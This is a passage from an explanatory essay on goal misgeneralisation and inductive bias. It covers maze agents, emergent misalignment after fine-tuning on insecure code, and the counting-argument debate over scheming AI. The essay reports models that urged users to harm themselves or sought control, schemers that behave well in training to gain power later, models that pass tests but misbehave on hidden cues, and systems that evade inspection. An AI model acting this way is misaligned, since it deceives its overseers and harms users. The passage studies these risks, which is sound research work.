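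All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when the share was 1 per cent. The best one succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But its adversary used a maze-solving algorithm to calculate the best possible reward exactly, and designers rarely have such an algorithm for real tasks. When the same method estimated the best reward from what the mouse had already achieved, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze. The mouse seldom earned a high reward there by chance, so the adversary could not accurately estimate how much reward the mouse was missing.

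A learner that discarded every goal contradicted by a reward would need only one clear counterexample, but these networks needed many. The number needed also seems to depend on the proxy, since the mouse gave up the dish much more readily than the corner. A stronger bias towards places than towards dishes would explain this, although the mazes differ in other ways too.

### Predicting preferences from training history

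If bias decides between goals that fit the data equally well, we might be able to measure the bias and predict the choice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) attempts this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then trained on another object, and some trained with a distractor that gave no reward. After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

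Training had not determined what the agents should do with most of these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents generally extended their preferences to objects of the same shape more than to objects of the same colour, whereas in Langosco and colleagues' maze, colour had mattered more. Both teams trained convolutional networks on images of mazes, so this type of architecture does not by itself determine which feature an agent will favour.

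Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. The model gives every object a value, and the agent is more likely to go for an object with a higher value. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level and changes the value of every other object in proportion to that object's similarity to the goal. Kernel regression follows the same rule for a single training example.

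Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a shape adds 2 to the similarity of two objects and sharing a colour adds 1, so an object's similarity to itself is 3. Training continues until the goal has a value of 3, at which point the agent reaches the goal 95 per cent of the time in an otherwise empty maze.

| Object | Trained on red cross only | Trained on red diamond only | Trained on red cross, then red diamond |
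|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Black cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Black diamond | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |

Training on the red cross has already given the red diamond a value of 1, so the next stage has to add only 2. This also raises the red cross's value by a third as much, because the two objects share a colour. When the agent then reaches one of the two, it chooses the red cross about two thirds of the time, although the latest training rewarded only the red diamond. It also values the black diamond less than if it had trained on the red diamond alone, because some of the red diamond's value comes from being red.

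Brown and Young found the same kinds of effects in their agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable while new features gained less. Their model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each network. When fitted to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

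Brown and Young interpret the fitted numbers as the degree to which the network treats objects as similar. Their results are good evidence that a similarity measure can predict which goal an agent will pursue, at least when goals are combinations of a few visible features. However, they used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. They also had to observe many agents to fit the similarities, so we cannot use the method to predict how an unfamiliar kind of network will generalise.

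### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

A similar choice arises when developers *fine-tune* language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same data also made the answers of newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, less aligned.

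This has the same structure as goal misgeneralisation, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the training data but lead to different answers to questions unrelated to code. It is not a standard case, though, since the training examples themselves show bad behaviour.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley's team used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. If the model had generalised only from the code, the educational version should have had the same effect. It seems instead to have treated giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user as similar to other ways of harming people, and giving it to a student as similar to other ways of helping them.

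Harmless examples can also have broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes another study by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on an outdated classification of birds unexpectedly changed the identity it seemed to have. Old bird names occur mostly in old books, so a model could fit these examples by learning to answer like someone from the past, which would affect its answers on many other subjects.

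Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues have studied why a model would learn the broad rule when the narrow one fits equally well. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* summarises Soligo's 2026 result as showing that the broad, persona-level solution is easier for the model. In earlier work, the same researchers found emergent misalignment even when fine-tuning could change the network's weights along only one direction.

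This resembles the simplicity bias of smaller networks. A rule such as "be harmful, but only when writing code" has an extra condition, like the rival to the odd-even rule. However, the outcome depends on how much each rule would change a model that has already learned a great deal, and we cannot judge that from the rule's length in English. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the effect to a harmful persona already in the model, others to the intentions that the data imply, and others to the training process. Each group has used different data and models, so nobody has been able to test these explanations against one another.

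Which bad behaviours carry over depends on which bad examples a model has seen, so the broad rule is probably not just "be harmful" either. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with thirteen fine-tuning data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. An earlier study they cite found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things.

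Some of the similarities are superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples contained responses of different lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned by alternating the training data. They concluded the effect is more fragile than earlier work had implied.

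Researchers have had mixed success in predicting these effects from a model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computed a geometric score from the untouched model to rank training sets by how much broad misalignment they cause, but the two most harmful sets did not score above the harmless educational one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had more success using a model's internal responses to test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's responses to training and test questions in moderately to highly similar directions. So there is some evidence that we can predict which questions will draw misaligned answers, but less that we can predict which training data will cause misalignment.

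### Changing the data or the bias

The most reliable remedy is to add data on which the intended goal and the proxy disagree. This worked in CoinRun, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network's bias. But the right data is hard to think of because, as Shah and colleagues point out, many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn that Alice likes meeting friends in restaurants, when she actually likes meeting them wherever she prefers at the time. To include a pandemic in the training data, its designers would have had to imagine one.

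Regret-based training can find situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy without anyone naming the proxy. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in those situations once the adversary has found them, and that the reward there is correct. These assumptions are reasonable for a maze with movable cheese, but much less so for code with errors that no engineer can detect, since nobody can then give the right reward.

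Extra data can also leave a different ambiguity in place. To counter emergent misalignment, some researchers recommend mixing ordinary, benign examples into the narrow training set. These examples count against the rule "always be harmful". But Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which some interventions only hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained certain cues, so the extra data had not ruled out "be harmful when these cues are present".

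Changing the bias could help even when nobody can produce the separating data. One could start from a different pretrained model, for example, or penalise large changes during fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues report that such penalties reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. Brown and Young's results suggest that an earlier stage of training can also act as a bias, since it affects how much an agent comes to value each feature of a later goal. But someone still has to know what the designers want, because a preference for shape over colour is useful if they want diagonal lines and harmful if they want yellow things.

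A system could also avoid choosing between the goals by keeping several policies that fit its training and asking a person whenever they disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the policies agree. Mitchell's count implies that a system keeping every function that fits the data would ask about every new case, so it still needs a bias to exclude most of those functions.

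Finally, designers could select agents by how they compute their actions as well as by what they do. In principle, this could separate an honest system from one that imitates its evaluator, even if both gave the same answers throughout training. Shah and colleagues think this approach is most promising for systems that deliberately deceive people, because such a system must represent that its behaviour is not what people want, though they add that a system might also learn to evade inspection. Inspection is also less likely to help with an agent like the one in CoinRun, which may contain no representation of the intended goal.

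## What can be inferred about a model's goals without knowing its bias

Brown and Young had to watch hundreds of their maze agents before they could predict which objects the agents would go for. Nobody can watch AI systems that do not exist yet, so some people count the goals that would fit a system's training without first working out which of those goals the training favours.

### The counting argument for scheming

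In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Unlike the agent in CoinRun, a schemer would understand that it was in training. It might, for example, care only about making paperclips but do whatever its trainers reward so that they leave its goal unchanged.

Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an *episode*, the stretch of activity over which they measure reward. Carlsmith states the counting argument roughly as follows:

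1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It has to value gold coins in the episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training serves them all.
3. So there are more schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
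4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith's argument assumes that scheming would be a good strategy for such goals, which is a separate question. It improves on a cruder argument, that a trained model will probably have a bad goal because most goals are not the ones designers want. By that reasoning, car factories would probably fail to make cars, because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith counts only models that earn a high reward, much as Mitchell's version space contains only hypotheses that fit the examples.

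Carlsmith does not accept the last step as it stands. The conclusion would follow if gradient descent were equally likely to select any model that performs well, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect training. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, the fact that his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is only weak evidence about where he ate.

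Even if far more goals lead to scheming than don't, the imbalance might not matter. If there were 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of goals, a hundred steps would be enough to cancel that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million. But the steps reduce the ratio only if something makes gradient descent favour non-schemers, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

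Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless we have good reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals that could lead to scheming makes it more plausible than, say, a model performing well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and suspects it may appeal to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

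He estimated the overall probability at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that similar reasoning would show that networks cannot generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to be right about new cases, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

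Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992 problems. The network generalised to new problems, even though the share of these functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is so small that standard software rounds it to zero.

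Networks generalise even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did hardly better than guessing on new data. Many had connection strengths close to those of a normally trained network, which was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Normal training therefore passes near many bad solutions and still ends at a good one.

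Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They reject the hazy version too, because there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Someone could accept this and still count goals instead of functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation, so if a network's goals explain its behaviour, we might give each goal equal probability. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are not more basic than behaviour, because attributing a goal to a network only describes patterns in what it does.

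The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at little black dots, since both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that a frog that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet aims at the right thing in every sense that matters.

This may settle what the frog wants, but not what it will do in an unlikely situation. Its past meals do not determine whether it will snap at black beads dangled over the pond or ignore them. Similarly, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, whether or not we say it had a goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

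### What held-out data can rule out

The no-free-lunch theorem supports the addition example. If training chose uniformly among the functions that fit the 992 problems, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. A network that adds correctly must therefore have a bias towards addition or something like it. This means that a uniform count over functions does not describe trained networks, and any argument that depends on one fails.

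But a bias that works on new problems of a familiar kind may fail on other kinds. Suppose we test two networks on adding two four-digit numbers. One network can add numbers of any length, and the other keeps only the last five digits of the answer. They give the same answer to every test problem, because no such sum has more than five digits. We could test them on millions of held-out problems of this kind without learning which network is which.

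Carlsmith made a similar point in reply to Belrose and Pope. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he went golfing. Counting the venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but that mistake tells us very little about which restaurant he prefers. In the same way, the fact that networks do not overfit is evidence against scheming only if schemers lack whatever property training favours. A schemer pursues the same goal on the training and test data and does well on both, so test accuracy does not distinguish it from an honest model.

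Belrose and Pope cite some evidence that goes beyond familiar data. In work by John Miller and colleagues, performance in training strongly predicted performance on test sets that looked fairly different. This makes some kinds of failure less likely, but CoinRun is an exception.

Carlsmith's reply seems right, but it also limits his own argument. In the addition example, the uniform count underestimated the chance of generalising by more than a hundred million orders of magnitude. A count of goals could be just as misleading if we don't know what training favours. From such a count we can infer that scheming is possible despite good performance in training, but not that it is likely.

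### Weighting the count by simplicity

Some defenders of the argument say they were counting settings of a network's connection strengths, not functions. Random settings tend to produce simple functions, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' small networks, so counting settings need not imply that networks overfit.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. Suppose a string of 20 bits describes a model, and all such strings are equally likely. If one kind of model is specified by its first 8 bits, the other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 strings describe it. If another kind is specified by its first 12 bits, only 256 strings describe it. The kind with the shorter specification is 16 times as likely, just as it would be under the universal prior.

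Byrnes argues that possible models with arbitrary goals, such as "aardvark" or "abacus", far outnumber those whose goal is helpfulness. He also argues that a goal defined as whatever is in a certain part of memory is simpler than helpfulness, because it takes less information to specify.

He assumes that the model can already plan and deceive, and so would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. He does not think this was true of the CoinRun agents, and he is unsure how well it describes current language models. He also accepts that a preference for fast computation counts against scheming, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its false story. But he thinks this evidence might be very weak.

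Another commenter questions whether counting the possibilities is useful once they have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Likewise, a huge number of strange rules fit a set of CoinRun levels in which a few coins have been moved, but agents trained on such levels still tended to learn to seek the coin. A defender of the counting argument replies that any reasonable weighting still puts most of the weight on goals that people do not want.

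That reply would need an estimate of how much weight each kind of goal receives, and nobody has measured this for advanced systems. One argument is that schemers can have simpler goals, because almost any goal can motivate scheming. Belrose and Pope counter that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Both arguments are relevant, but we cannot get a probability from either without knowing how strong the biases are.

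Equal weights give different answers depending on what we weight equally. In 2026, critics of counting arguments illustrated this with a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If we draw a random chord across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside? The answer depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

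Defenders replied that some choices of what to count are more reasonable than others. For example, we could count every setting of an enormous transformer's weights that would make it superintelligent. They expect that only a vanishingly small fraction of these would make it friendly. But perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, and evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. So a property that is rare among the possibilities can still be common among the results. To find out whether friendliness is such a property, we have to study how training selects among networks.

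### When behaviour is fully known

All these arguments try to predict what a system will do in situations that nobody has observed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even watching a system in every possible situation would not be enough to identify its goals. Their paper is about inferring human preferences so that machines can serve them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

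An agent can be modelled as a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair fits the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy. Every reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

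Suppose the papaya buyer always picks soft fruit. She may like soft papayas and choose well, hate them and choose as badly as possible, or have no preferences and pick soft ones out of habit.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Given any pair that fits, we can compute π with a short extra program that applies the planner to the reward function, then use another short program to turn π into an absurd pair. One such pair has a planner that always produces π and a reward function that gives zero for everything. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising long running times does not solve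 the problem either.

Simplicity also barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that negates every reward function before applying p. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does, and its program is hardly any longer. An assistant that inferred −R for the papaya buyer would choose hard papayas for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable pair has to specify exactly how irrational people are, and in what ways. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so choosing one standard adds information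 that behaviour does not contain.

Critics have replied that these considerations show only that the reasonable pair is complex. It could still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour if the brain combines preferences with planning. They add that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, which most people still trust, because we could describe the history of the universe with empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

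These objections weaken the conjecture, but they are less effective against the reversed pair. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it hardly matters which we choose. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) also make the same predictions about the papaya buyer, but they imply opposite instructions for an assistant. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong similarly says that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do.

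To choose between the pairs, we need assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Economists often assume that people choose what they prefer. A weaker assumption is that people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes. This rules out the reversed planner, but it leads to wrong conclusions when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with a planner that makes random mistakes and then adjusting it to fit systematic ones. Because people often agree about each other's preferences and errors, they must already share assumptions of this kind. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system that understands human concepts might need only a simple reference to them.

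Looking at how an agent makes its decisions could also help us infer its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if we can tell what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder for a brain or a neural network.

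The same ambiguity affects the CoinRun agent. Its goal may be to reach the wall, and it is good at doing so, or its goal may be to get the coin, and it is bad at looking for it. Researchers usually choose the first description because they assume that the agent plans competently, but they cannot confirm that assumption from its behaviour alone.

### Naming the regularity

AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that any explanation of why a learner generalises must name the regularity in the world that the learner exploits. An explanation that doesn't is incomplete or wrong. For example, the ability to approximate any continuous function cannot fully explain why neural networks learn well, because some kernel methods have it too and learn much less well in practice. The same requirement should apply to predictions of failure, because someone who predicts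 a particular wrong generalisation is also making a claim about the learner's bias.

We can use this rule to test a pessimistic argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote them as saying that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting friendly, and that most of them would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard enough. "Most" here is a count of possible goals, and in the quoted passage Yudkowsky and Soares identify no regularity that would make the count a guide to what training produces.

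A uniform count over functions would also predict that the AI becomes incompetent in new situations, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be extremely competent. Their prediction therefore requires a bias that preserves skill but not the intended goal. Such a bias could arise because false beliefs about the world cause mistakes in many tasks, so training tends to correct them, but training does not correct a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one. Experiments can test this explanation, and CoinRun fits it well. But it applies only while training rewards both goals equally, so it does not support the stronger claim that almost any training will produce a bad goal.

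Barnett and colleagues defend the optimistic view that "You do get what you train for." They argue that evolution can shape an animal's motives only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compare this with human learning, in which a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to agree.

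Direct control over every connection explains why a network fits its training data, but not which goal it learns when several fit equally well. The example of the child relies on the fact that children extend moral rules to new cases much as their elders do. She may have to decide, for instance, whether it is wrong to sell furniture in instalments for more than the cash price. Her elders can probably predict her answer because they share her sense of which transactions are alike. To apply this to networks, we would need evidence that they share that sense too.

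Barnett and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind when they point out that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as alien, such as antisemitism, is recognisably human. It is plausible that networks trained on human writing generalise in human ways, and researchers can test this. But generalising in human ways would not guarantee good behaviour, since the models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code also resembled a familiar kind of person.

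They also note that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that did not appear in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting that these systems are only pretending to be friendly to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. Many motives are possible, but without specific evidence we don't take the sinister ones seriously.

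This is reasonable for cookies because we have a lot of experience with colleagues, and they very rarely poison anyone. The record of current AI systems is comparable evidence about similar systems. It supports the same conclusion about much more capable systems only if they resemble current ones in whatever determines their goals. Barnett et al. give less evidence for that resemblance than for the good behaviour of current systems.
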